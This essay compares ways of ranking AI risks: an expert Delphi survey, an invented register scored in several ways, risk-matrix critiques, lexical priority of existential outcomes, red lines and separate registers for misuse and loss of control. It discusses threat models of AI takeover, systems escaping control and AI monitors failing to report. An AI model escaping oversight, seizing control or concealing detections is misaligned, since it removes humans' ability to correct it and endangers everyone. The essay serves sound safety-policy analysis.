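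When assessors have several scenarios for one aspect of a system, the workbook reports the highest risk level among them, so that mild scenarios don't lower the result for a grave one. Teams also keep the highest estimate that remains after discussion. Both rules guard against underestimating a risk, but they push results upwards, and a team that writes more scenarios has more chances of getting a high result. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that another team might not reproduce the levels for unprecedented events. They released the workbook as an early version, still in its first user tests.

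### What 272 experts did with a five-level scale

Saeri and colleagues ran their survey as a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Descriptions of ten kinds of harm defined the levels. For example, "substantial" meant up to 99 casualties or $100 million in losses, and "severe" meant up to a million deaths or $10 billion. Three of the ten kinds were harms to civil rights, democratic norms and privacy, so the scale covered political harms that a count of deaths and financial losses would leave out. An authoritarian takeover counted as severe, and a global "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic.

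The experts answered twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures. Under current practice, they gave AI pursuing its own goals against human ones about a 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, compared with 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With the extra measures, the figures fell to 9% and 12%.

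The gap between 21% and 17% is too small to rank the two risks. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes both figures. The two panels also differed, because experts rated only the risks they claimed expertise in. There were 84 such experts for weapons and cyberattacks and 125 for AI pursuing its own goals.

The experts' written comments show that they had different events in mind, so 17% is not an estimate of takeover. One expected many narrow systems to cause smaller failures, so gave less weight to the extremes than someone expecting a single superintelligence would. Another thought that by 2030 misaligned systems could carry out sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

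Average scores hid much of the difference between risks. Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 3.49 out of 5 and false information averaged 3.44, but the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance of catastrophe and false information only 12.8%. An average treats the step from severe to catastrophic as equal to the step from negligible to minor, so a risk with many middling outcomes can score almost as high as one with a much higher chance of catastrophe.

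The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. Five stayed above 10% with the extra measures. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating the 18 risks as independent, which would make at least one catastrophe about 85% likely if each risk had a 10% chance. They note that catastrophes are likely to be correlated and that the experts never estimated the joint probability.

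The result also depends on how the scale defines a catastrophe. In forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths, the estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The panel has limits too. Its members were AI risk specialists rating the dangers they worked on, and some had nominated themselves. Such people may worry more than their peers, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

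In pilot tests, the scale's catastrophic level started at losses of $10 billion, but some risks already cost more than that every year. Saeri and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to $100 billion, but left losses between the two figures without a level. E4's $50 billion would fall into that gap. The experts' severity scores also didn't always match their concerns. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity, but eighth when they named the three risks that concerned them most. The scale may have left out something they cared about, or they may have named risks that were on their minds.

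### Scoring the illustrative register

The register needs only three attributes to show how scoring works. The bands below are invented, like the register itself.

| Points | Deaths | Economic loss | Lost human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Under $1 million | None |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | $1 million to $100 million | Staff lose control of an AI system but regain it |
| 2 | 10 to 999 | $100 million to $10 billion | Regaining control takes a national effort |
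| 3 | 1,000 to 99,999 | $10 billion to $1 trillion | People permanently lose control of an essential service |
| 4 | 100,000 to 9,999,999 | $1 trillion to $100 trillion | People permanently lose control of a country |
| 5 | 10 million or more | $100 trillion or more | People permanently lose control of the world |

Severity is the equally weighted average of the three attribute scores. The likelihood score is 1 for an annual probability below 0.2%, 2 for 0.2% to 1%, 3 for 1% to 5%, 4 for 5% to 25% and 5 for anything higher. National risk registers use similar bands. The last column shows severity multiplied by likelihood.

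| Entry | Deaths | Economic loss | Lost control | Severity | Likelihood | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: ransomware wave | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 5 | 6.67 |
| E2: pandemic | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | 2 | 5.33 |
| E3: takeover that kills everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| E4: takeover without deaths | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| E5: contained breakout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 5 | 3.33 |

On severity alone, scoring several dimensions raises E4 from the bottom to a tie with the pandemic, well above the contained breakout, as supporters of the method promise. The tie depends entirely on the weights, though. If lost control gets more than a third of the weight, with the rest split evenly, E4 ranks above the pandemic, and if it gets less, E4 ranks below. Equal weights are less neutral than they may look, because they imply that wrecking the whole economy without killing anyone would be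 as bad as killing everyone and leaving the economy intact. Few people would accept that after comparing the full swing on each dimension.

The severity scores also give similar values to very different events. E3 kills 1,600 times as many people as the pandemic but scores less than twice as high. Even that score depends on counting lost money and power, although E3 leaves no survivors to have either. An assessor who scored E3 only for deaths, to avoid counting the same loss three times, would give it 1.67, which is below the pandemic's score.

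Multiplying by likelihood makes the ranking worse. Ransomware comes first, and the three entries that involve deaths rank in the reverse of their order by expected deaths. E4 is last again, below a breakout that staff contained.

No choice of weights can rank E4 above the breakout, E5. After multiplication, both score 5 for lost control, but E5 scores 5 for economic loss and E4 scores 3, so E4 can at most tie. E3 could rank above ransomware, but only if lost control received more than half the total weight.

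More precise likelihoods wouldn't help either. With actual probabilities in place of the bands, ransomware would score 0.67, the breakout 0.6, the pandemic 0.013 and E3 0.0005. The problem is the severity scale, which shrinks a 1,600-fold difference in deaths to less than twofold. The likelihood bands partly hide this distortion because they shrink differences in probability too.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

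A risk matrix is a grid that rates risks by likelihood and severity bands, and one way to fill it in is to multiply the two ranks. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed such grids mathematically, taking the true size of a risk to be its likelihood multiplied by its loss. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, possibly less than 10%. Many of the other pairs get the same rating even though one risk is much larger.

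His most serious finding is that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when the likelihood of risks tends to fall as their severity rises. For example, a matrix might split likelihood and severity at 0.5 on scales from 0 to 1, and rate a risk "high" if both values are above 0.5, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 gets "medium", with an expected loss of 0.09. A risk with 0.375 on both gets "low", although its expected loss is 0.14. If all the risks lie along the line where likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, every "medium" risk has a smaller expected loss than every "low" one.

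In AI registers, the common entries tend to be small and the worst ones rare. The invented register was built the same way, and its scores come out reversed, as we would expect from Cox's analysis.

Cox also asked what a sound matrix would need. He proposed three conditions:

- Every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one.
- A tiny increase in likelihood and severity should not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top.
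- Risks of equal size should get the same category, as far as the grid allows.

He proved that a matrix can meet all three only if every cell in its lowest likelihood band and every cell in its lowest severity band has the lowest priority. This is because these bands start at zero, so each of their cells includes risks that are almost nil.

Both takeovers fall in the illustrative register's lowest likelihood band, which runs from 0 to 0.2%. To meet Cox's conditions, a matrix with those bands would have to give human extinction the lowest priority, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would fall in the same cell.

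Cox had two further objections. A priority category doesn't show where to spend money, since that also depends on what each safeguard costs and how much risk it removes. And the ratings that go into a matrix are partly subjective. For example, *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that curators of an AI incident database often rate the severity of the same incident differently because the facts are incomplete.

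Vei and colleagues use only the order of the severity levels, so they don't treat level 4 as twice as bad as level 2. They measure how unevenly each kind of harm is spread across the levels. In their data, political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and they recommend tackling those first. But their method needs recorded incidents, so it can't rank an AI takeover.

### Repairing the scores

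Most of these faults can be fixed. The simplest fix is to use logarithmic bands, in which each level is a fixed multiple of the one below, and to extend them low enough to separate rare events. Wisakanto and colleagues use likelihood levels that do this down to 1 in 100 million. With these levels, E3 no longer shares a band with practically impossible events.

Multiplying ranks is unreliable even with better bands, because the result depends on how the bands are numbered. If the five likelihood bands in the illustrative register were numbered 4 to 8 instead of 1 to 5, E3 would come first with 20, the pandemic would have 13.3, and ransomware would tie with E4 at 10.7, even though the risks themselves would be the same.

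Adding the scores removes this problem, since renumbering a scale then shifts every entry by the same amount. It is also the right operation for logarithmic bands:

log(likelihood × harm) = log(likelihood) + log(harm)

Severity and likelihood scores can be added only if a point stands for the same multiple on both scales. In the illustrative register, each point for deaths or money stands for a hundredfold increase, so likelihood should lose one point for each hundredfold fall below certainty. The pandemic, at 0.5% a year, loses 1.15 points, and each takeover loses 2.

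The second column of figures below adds these likelihood points to the average severity. E3 now ranks first and the pandemic second, as they do by expected deaths. E4 is still almost level with the contained breakout, because averaging lowers the score of a harm that falls mainly on one attribute. If an event kills 100 times as many people but is 100 times less likely, its expected deaths stay the same, but its average severity rises by only a third of a point while its likelihood score falls by a full point.

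| Entry | Ranks multiplied | Logarithms added, average severity | Logarithms added, highest severity, open top |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: ransomware wave | 6.67 | 1.18 | 1.85 |
| E2: pandemic | 5.33 | 1.52 | 2.85 |
| E3: takeover that kills everyone | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| E4: takeover without deaths | 2.67 | 0.67 | 3 |
| E5: contained breakout | 3.33 | 0.64 | 0.98 |

The last column uses each entry's highest score instead of the average. This works if a given level means roughly the same amount of harm on every attribute, as it does for deaths and money, whose bands line up at $10 million per death. Ignoring the lower scores makes little difference, since each point on the scale is a hundredfold increase in harm, and three equally large harms together would score only about a quarter of a point higher than one of them.

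The column also includes an open-ended top level, so that extinction no longer scores the same as a disaster that kills 10 million people. Continuing the bands adds a level 6 for one billion deaths or more, which raises E3 by a point and separates it from E4. This change alone wouldn't have fixed the multiplied scores, because E3 would have risen only to 5.33, still below the score for ransomware.

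These repairs bring scoring close to the first method. The last column is roughly expected harm on a logarithmic scale, with lost control converted into deaths. The conversion is harder to see because it happens when someone places permanent loss of control over the world at level 5, beside events that kill between 10 million and one billion people. Spread over eight billion people, that treats each person's loss of control as equal to between 1/800 and 1/8 of a death.

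E4 and the pandemic tie in expected harm when the value for lost control is 1/32, which is inside that range. E4's lead of 0.15 points therefore results from where the bands happen to fall. To rank the two, an assessor would have to choose a more precise value for lost control, a judgement that scoring seemed to make unnecessary.

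## Giving existential outcomes absolute priority

Expected harm and multi-attribute scoring both need exchange rates between harms, such as how many people losing all power would be as bad as one death. Lexical priority avoids the hardest of these rates by ranking risks by existential outcomes first and using other harms only to break ties. This prevents any number of ransomware waves from ranking above human extinction, as they can when an assessor multiplies likelihood and severity ranks.

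### From Rawls's ordering to Bostrom's rule

To apply lexical priority, an assessor needs two numbers for each entry: *p*, the yearly probability that it leads to an existential outcome, and *h*, the expected harm of every other kind. Entry A ranks above entry B if either:

- *p* is higher for A than for B, or
- *p* is the same for both, and *h* is higher for A.

The assessor can choose between safeguards in the same way, by picking the one that leaves the lowest total probability of an existential outcome. Other harms affect the choice only if two safeguards leave exactly the same probability.

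"Lexical" is short for "lexicographical" and refers to the way dictionaries order words. Every word that starts with "a" comes before every word that starts with "b", whatever the later letters are. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) ordered principles of justice this way. In his theory, a society must secure equal basic liberties before it considers how to distribute wealth, so it can't trade some people's liberties for economic growth. This ban holds only under "reasonably favorable conditions", as *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* points out.

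Rawls considered a lexical order, in which people satisfy one principle before turning to the next, as a way to avoid balancing principles by intuition. He saw that it works only if people can fully satisfy the first principle, because otherwise the later ones never apply. A society can secure equal liberties and move on, but it can never finish maximising total welfare, because it could always produce a little more. Minimising the probability of extinction has the same problem. Some further safeguard would always lower it slightly, so a company that followed the rule strictly would never address ransomware. Rawls thought that a lexical order "cannot be strictly correct" in general, though it might be a useful approximation in special conditions.

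The philosopher Nick Bostrom arrived at a similar-looking rule by counting lives. In a 2003 essay, he argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for people who want to maximise total expected wellbeing, as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) proposed a rule he called "maxipok". Under this rule, anyone acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

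Bostrom supported the rule with a rough calculation. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for a century, then 10 million billion people have yet to live. Cutting the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million of those lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as directly saving a million people.

Bostrom described maxipok as at best a rule of thumb and accepted that people have other moral aims, so it does not amount to lexical priority. His calculation also gives extinction a finite weight. With 10 million billion lives at stake, the pandemic in the illustrative register (E2), at 25,000 expected deaths a year, is as bad as a 1-in-400-billion yearly chance of extinction. If the chance of extinction were any smaller, the pandemic would rank first by Bostrom's arithmetic, whereas under lexical priority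 extinction would rank first however small its chance.

### Parfit's comparison and the argument from irreversibility

The best-known argument for treating extinction as special comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

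With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million alive. Killing those 80 million as well would add only about 1% to the death toll. But the survivors could rebuild, and Parfit noted that Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. A war that killed everyone would therefore also prevent almost all of the history humanity could have had.

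Someone can reject Parfit's comparison by denying that it is a loss when possible people never come to exist. On that view, a war that kills 99% of people does nearly all the harm of one that kills everyone. Even if we accept the comparison, it supports a very large difference in severity, not an infinite one. An assessor could account for that difference by counting future lives, as Bostrom did, and still weigh extinction against other harms.

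Irreversibility is a different reason, and it doesn't depend on how many people might live. After a ransomware wave or a pandemic, people can find out what went wrong, compensate victims and improve their safeguards, but nobody can correct the mistake after extinction or a permanent AI takeover. People who are unsure what a good future would look like have particular reason to keep the ability to change course. This argument has an advantage over Parfit's because it covers the takeover without deaths (E4) as well as the one that kills everyone (E3).

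But smaller losses can also be irreversible. Each of the five million deaths in the pandemic is permanent, and so is the loss of a species or a language. A supporter who wants to give priority only to existential outcomes has to add that these outcomes end everyone's options at once, which makes the argument about size again. People give up a good deal to keep options open, but they don't usually give up everything else for a slightly better chance of doing so.

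### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, assigns each outcome a number and ranks options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences fit this theory if they satisfy a few axioms. Giving existential outcomes lexical priority violates one of these axioms, continuity.

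Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some probability *q*, above 0 and below 1, at which the person is indifferent between:

- B for certain, and
- a gamble that gives C with probability *q* and A otherwise.

Let A be an uneventful year, B a pandemic that kills five million people, and C human extinction. Under continuity, the person would accept some chance *q* of extinction, perhaps a tiny one, to avoid the certain pandemic. If only the deaths of people alive today count, the largest acceptable *q* is 1 in 1,600. If Bostrom's 10 million billion future lives count too, it is about 1 in 2 billion. Under lexical priority no such *q* exists, so the person would let five million people die to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of extinction.

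A supporter can reply that continuity is an assumption, which people can reject without contradicting themselves. The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences which satisfy the other axioms still fit an orderly theory, in which each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one. The axiom alone therefore doesn't seem to refute lexical priority, so the case against lexical priority has to rest on the choices it leads to.

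Those choices can be very hard to accept. A company might have money for only one of two safeguards, one that lowers the yearly probability of takeover by one in a trillion and one that prevents the pandemic entirely. Counting only people alive today, the first saves an expected 0.008 lives a year and the second saves 25,000, about three million times as many. If the pandemic has no chance of causing extinction, lexical priority still favours the first. The tie-breaker would rarely help, because two safeguards almost never leave exactly the same existential probability, so in practice the 25,000 deaths would not affect the decision.

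### Absolute rules when nobody is certain

Ethical theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences face a similar problem. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person but acceptable to kill an attacker. The rescuers don't know whether the skier means to cause the avalanche, so they can't apply an absolute rule until someone decides how sure they must be of the skier's intent.

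In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) extended the problem to every theory in which one consideration always outweighs another. He found three possible answers and rejected them all.

With zero tolerance, the rule forbids any act that has any chance of leading to the forbidden outcome. Almost every act has some chance of almost any result, so the rule forbids nearly everything. It would bar a developer from releasing a model and might also bar withholding it, since the model might have helped prevent some other disaster.

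With maximal tolerance, the rule applies only when the outcome is certain. No developer will ever be certain that a model will end humanity, so the rule would never apply.

The third answer is a probability threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. Suppose a company plans two model releases, each with large benefits and a 0.9-in-10,000 chance of takeover. Each release is acceptable whether or not the company makes the other, but together they carry a chance of about 1.8 in 10,000, which exceeds the threshold and is therefore forbidden. Huemer finds it hard to believe that two independent acts could each be right but wrong together.

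Huemer uses criminal trials to illustrate the problems with an obvious fix, which is to apply the threshold to the total risk from a series of acts. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, they would almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so the rule would forbid the whole court system. If each jury had to allow for the risks that earlier juries took, the standard of proof would rise towards certainty. If jurors counted only their own past cases, defendants would face different standards depending on who sat on the jury.

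A shared limit is less absurd for AI than for juries. Governments already divide limits on total pollution among factories, and they could divide a limit on takeover risk among developers. A company's permission to release a model would then depend on how much of the limit its rivals had used, which is awkward but not obviously unjust.

Huemer also considered a limit on the risk to each person. This works fairly well for courts, where a different defendant bears each risk. It doesn't help with extinction, because every release would threaten the same eight billion people. It can also favor spreading a risk across more people. In Huemer's example, a soldier can end a war by shooting one person who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians. Under a limit of 10% per person, the soldier has to destroy a city,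 because each civilian then faces only a 10% risk.

Huemer's own solution is to give the important consideration a large but finite weight. If certain extinction has weight *W*, a probability *p* of extinction has weight *p* × *W*. This is the expected-harm method with a high value for extinction, and it lets other harms count again.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

A large finite weight can still produce extreme results. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates this with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in a billion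 trillion of living another day.

Each swap looks sensible, but the whole series looks crazy. Beckstead and Thomas proved that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness:** a person should give up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain.
- **Timidity:** in some cases a person may refuse a slightly lower probability of success, however much larger the gain would be.
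- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Maximizing expected value with no upper limit on the number of lives is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense. They also showed that, with a few mild assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite gain to any finite gain. An assessor who reasons this way therefore returns to lexical priority if they treat extinction as an infinite loss, but not if they treat it as a finite one, even one as large as Bostrom's 10 million billion lives.

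Timidity has difficulties of its own. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. The engineer repeats the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves a vast number of people with probability 9.9% and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person could prefer the original machine, although every change made it better.

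Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts a view very close to recklessness. His main example is a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria or fund speculative physics with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson admits that funding the physics feels wrong even to him, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. People who reject the view have to let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including what happened in ancient Egypt.

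He also gives evidence that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors convicted about as readily on a fingerprint match with a 1-in-100 chance of error as on one with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. Many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. So if a 1-in-10,000 chance of takeover feels too small to matter, that feeling is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

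The debate remains open. Russell (2021) raised objections to the arguments from remote events in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson answered those objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney takes the middle position that a reasonable person may either take or decline such long shots.

Even if Wilkinson is right, lexical priority doesn't follow. He argues that for any tiny probability, some prize is large enough to make the gamble worthwhile. Lexical priority requires one particular outcome to come first however unlikely it is. If extinction is a loss of fixed size, someone who accepts his argument can still agree that a small enough chance of it matters less than a pandemic.

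Some philosophers would ignore tiny probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and the naturalist Buffon later proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Both takeovers in the illustrative register have exactly this probability per year, so whether the assessor counts them depends on the period over which the register measures risk. The same risk is about 1 in 3.7 million per day, which the assessor would ignore, but about 1% per century, which the assessor would count.

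Beckstead and Thomas partly fixed this by ignoring only the most extreme results of each option, up to a small total probability. That prevents an assessor from making a risk disappear by splitting it into many similar scenarios. But an option whose chance of saving one life is just above the limit would still beat an option whose chance of saving any number of lives is just below it. Discounting small probabilities may also change less than its supporters hope. Petra Kosonen argues that the far future can still matter most even after this discounting (*Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*).

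### Misuse under an existential rule

Lexical priority does not settle whether loss of control ranks above misuse, because misuse can also end in extinction. If the pandemic's five million deaths are a typical toll, and one such pandemic in 10,000 kills everyone, then a likelihood of 0.5% a year gives a 5-in-10-million yearly chance of extinction.

The assessor therefore has to rank every entry by its probability of an existential outcome, whether the harm comes from loss of control or misuse. The table sets this probability to zero, by assumption, for the ransomware wave (E1) and the contained breakout (E5). The assessor breaks ties by expected deaths, then by expected dollar losses.

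| Entry | Yearly chance of extinction | Rank if only extinction counts | Yearly chance of extinction or permanent takeover | Rank if permanent takeover also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: ransomware wave | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| E2: pandemic | 0.00005% | 2 | 0.00005% | 3 |
| E3: takeover that kills everyone | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| E4: takeover without deaths | 0 | 5 | 0.01% | 2 |
| E5: contained breakout | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

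The takeover that kills everyone ranks first under either definition. It is 200 times as likely as extinction from the pandemic. The pandemic would rank above it if more than one in 50 such pandemics killed everyone. The order therefore depends on the share of these pandemics that would cause extinction, which is among the least certain figures in the assessment because nobody has observed a pandemic of that kind.

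Ordinary misuse raises the same difficulty. If one ransomware wave in a million set off a war that ended humanity, ransomware would be as likely as the pandemic to cause extinction, although its expected deaths are a thousandth of the pandemic's. An assessor who ignored probabilities below 1 in 100,000 would avoid such comparisons, but would also ignore the pandemic's chance of causing extinction.

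Measured by expected deaths, that chance of extinction adds 4,000 a year to the pandemic's 25,000. It deserves attention, but the other 25,000 deaths still matter. Lexical priority makes them irrelevant, so a safeguard that prevented most pandemics but not the very worst would get almost no credit.

### Whether permanent disempowerment counts

E4 moves from last to second when the definition changes. No other method makes E4's rank depend so heavily on wording. Someone who values self-government for its own sake will probably count permanent disempowerment as a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but someone who mainly cares about wellbeing may not if the AI systems treat people well.

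Bostrom's definition refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the destruction of its potential. AI systems that killed everyone might themselves be intelligent life from Earth. If they went on to build a valuable future, even E3 might not qualify as existential. An assessor who wants E3 at the top should therefore write "human extinction" into the rule.

Wherever the threshold for an existential outcome is set, losses just short of it get no priority. Forethought's essay *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which governments could form a world government that cuts extinction risk from 1% to 0% but imposes permanent authoritarian control, making all future civilisation 5% less valuable. If the best future is worth 100, the status quo has an expected value of 99 and the world government 95. An assessor who gave absolute priority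 to preventing existential outcomes would still choose the world government, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as existential.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok works only if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If many fall in between, people can do a lot of good by improving futures in which humanity survives. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replied that a rule of thumb isn't true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. That is a reasonable defence of Bostrom, but it is little help to someone who wants a strict ordering, which has to give acceptable answers every time.

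The example matters for AI safeguards because some measures against takeover would concentrate power in a few people. An assessor using a strict rule couldn't count that concentration against them unless it became an existential outcome itself.

### Ceilings, maximin and red lines

A fixed ceiling on the probability of takeover keeps part of lexical priority without requiring endless reductions. The company must first bring the probability below the ceiling, and can then weigh the remaining risk against other harms. This meets Rawls's condition if the company can get below the ceiling and show that it has.

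During the Manhattan Project, scientists considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to an account that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been above about three in a million. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark similarly urged AI companies, before they build a highly advanced system, to calculate the chance that people would lose control of it.

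If Compton's figure of three in a million is the yearly ceiling, the two takeovers in the illustrative register, with a combined probability of 0.02%, are about 67 times too likely, so the company would reduce them first. If safeguards then eliminated E4 and lowered E3's probability to three in a million, E3 would account for 24,000 expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than the pandemic. The company could then put the pandemic first, which strict lexical priority would not allow while E3 remained more likely than the pandemic to cause extinction.

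Huemer's problems with thresholds still apply. If 30 developers each keep their risk just below three in a million, the total is about 1 in 11,000, close to E3's original likelihood, so the ceiling should cover all developers together. The ceiling also creates a jump in priorities. Reducing E3's likelihood from 3.1 to 2.9 in a million would save 1,600 expected lives a year, yet it would take priority over saving 25,000 from the pandemic. If no one can demonstrate that takeover risk is below the ceiling, the company never addresses the other harms, just as under the strict rule.

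The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a limited use of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) he keeps cost-benefit analysis as the normal method, but he thinks maximin can be reasonable when regulators can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. Without these limits, maximin gives E3 the same rank as a pandemic that might kill everyone, because the worst outcome is the same. Bostrom rejected maximin for existential risk. He pointed out that no option removes the possibility of extinction, so the best plan under maximin would be to enjoy the time left.

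Supporters of red lines would ban particular acts or abilities regardless of the estimated probability of harm. In 2024 a group of scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a statement in Beijing proposing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The list covers both misuse and loss of control, and the signatories didn't have to decide which was worse. In 2025 a wider group of scientists and public figures asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026.

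Inspectors can test whether a system can copy itself far more easily than they can estimate the chance of takeover. But they still have to decide how much evidence they need to conclude that a system has crossed a line. If any suspicion were enough, no advanced model could pass, and if they required certainty, a developer could keep using a system that had very probably crossed it.

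## Keeping separate registers for misuse and loss of control

A company that keeps separate registers for misuse and loss of control extends the approach of the Beijing statement to every risk it tracks. It limits both kinds of risk without deciding which is worse.

### Different adversaries, evidence and safeguards

The best argument for separate registers is that the two harms call for different work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI systems that perform as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It groups risks by the safeguards they need. In misuse, the adversary is a user who tells the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment it is the AI system itself, which knowingly causes harm that the developer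 did not intend. Misalignment here includes systems that actively escape control.

To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues would keep dangerous abilities away from people who might abuse them. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for suspicious use, restrict access to vetted customers and protect the weights from theft. But vetting customers doesn't prevent harm that a model causes on its own. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues want developers first to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals, using AI systems to help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone. In case that training fails, developers should also limit the model's permissions and monitor it closely, as they would an employee who might be working against the company.

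Tests can show that a model lacks the ability to cause severe harm, which rules out severe harm of either kind. Once a model has that ability, misuse and loss of control also require different evidence. A developer worried about misuse can ask a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to try to get past the safeguards. A developer worried about misalignment has to show that the model wouldn't try to cause harm, or that monitors would catch the attempt in time. If the monitors are AI systems, they may also be misaligned and fail to report what they detect.

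The baseline for measuring risk can also differ between misuse and loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, describes how developers measure marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is already possible with other tools. This makes sense for misuse, because withholding a model may prevent little harm if attackers can use a rival's instead, but much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's escaped system doesn't make a developer's own system safer.

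A company therefore needs biologists and security specialists for the misuse list and alignment researchers for the loss-of-control list, and the two groups can't easily do each other's jobs. Telling them that a takeover that kills everyone (E3) ranks above the pandemic (E2) might not change what either group does. The ranking could also easily be wrong, because E3 has 32 times the expected deaths of E2, and published takeover probabilities vary by more than that. With separate lists, a bad estimate of takeover risk can't distort the order of the misuse entries.

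### Thresholds as gates

The Forum describes two thresholds that developers apply in sequence. When a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer checks it against an acceptable deployment threshold, which sets how far safeguards must reduce the risk before release. A similar threshold can apply to further training. The Forum considers this "if-then" structure particularly useful for harms that haven't happened yet. Developers don't have to invest in safeguards too early, but they have a definite trigger for adding them.

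With parallel registers, a company applies these thresholds to each list separately. It releases a model only if both of these are true:

- the remaining misuse risk is at or below the misuse limit, and
- the remaining loss-of-control risk is at or below the loss-of-control limit.

The two limits don't need the same unit. Suppose a company with the illustrative register accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths a year from misuse and at most a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of takeover. It exceeds both limits, with 25,025 expected deaths from misuse and a combined takeover probability of 0.02%, which is 20 times the limit. If better safeguards made the pandemic and the ransomware wave (E1) 30 times less likely, expected deaths from misuse would fall to about 834, which is within the limit. The company would still have to hold the model back because of the takeover risk. Since an improvement in one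 list can't make up for a failure in the other, the company doesn't have to decide how many pandemics are as bad as a takeover.

The company implicitly compares the two kinds of harm when it chooses the limits. A 1-in-100,000 chance of E3 amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year, so these limits allow up to 80 times as many expected deaths from takeover as from misuse. There may be a good reason for this, such as the difficulty of demonstrating a lower probability of takeover. But the company should give its reason, because outsiders can work out the ratio and will otherwise have to guess why the company chose it.

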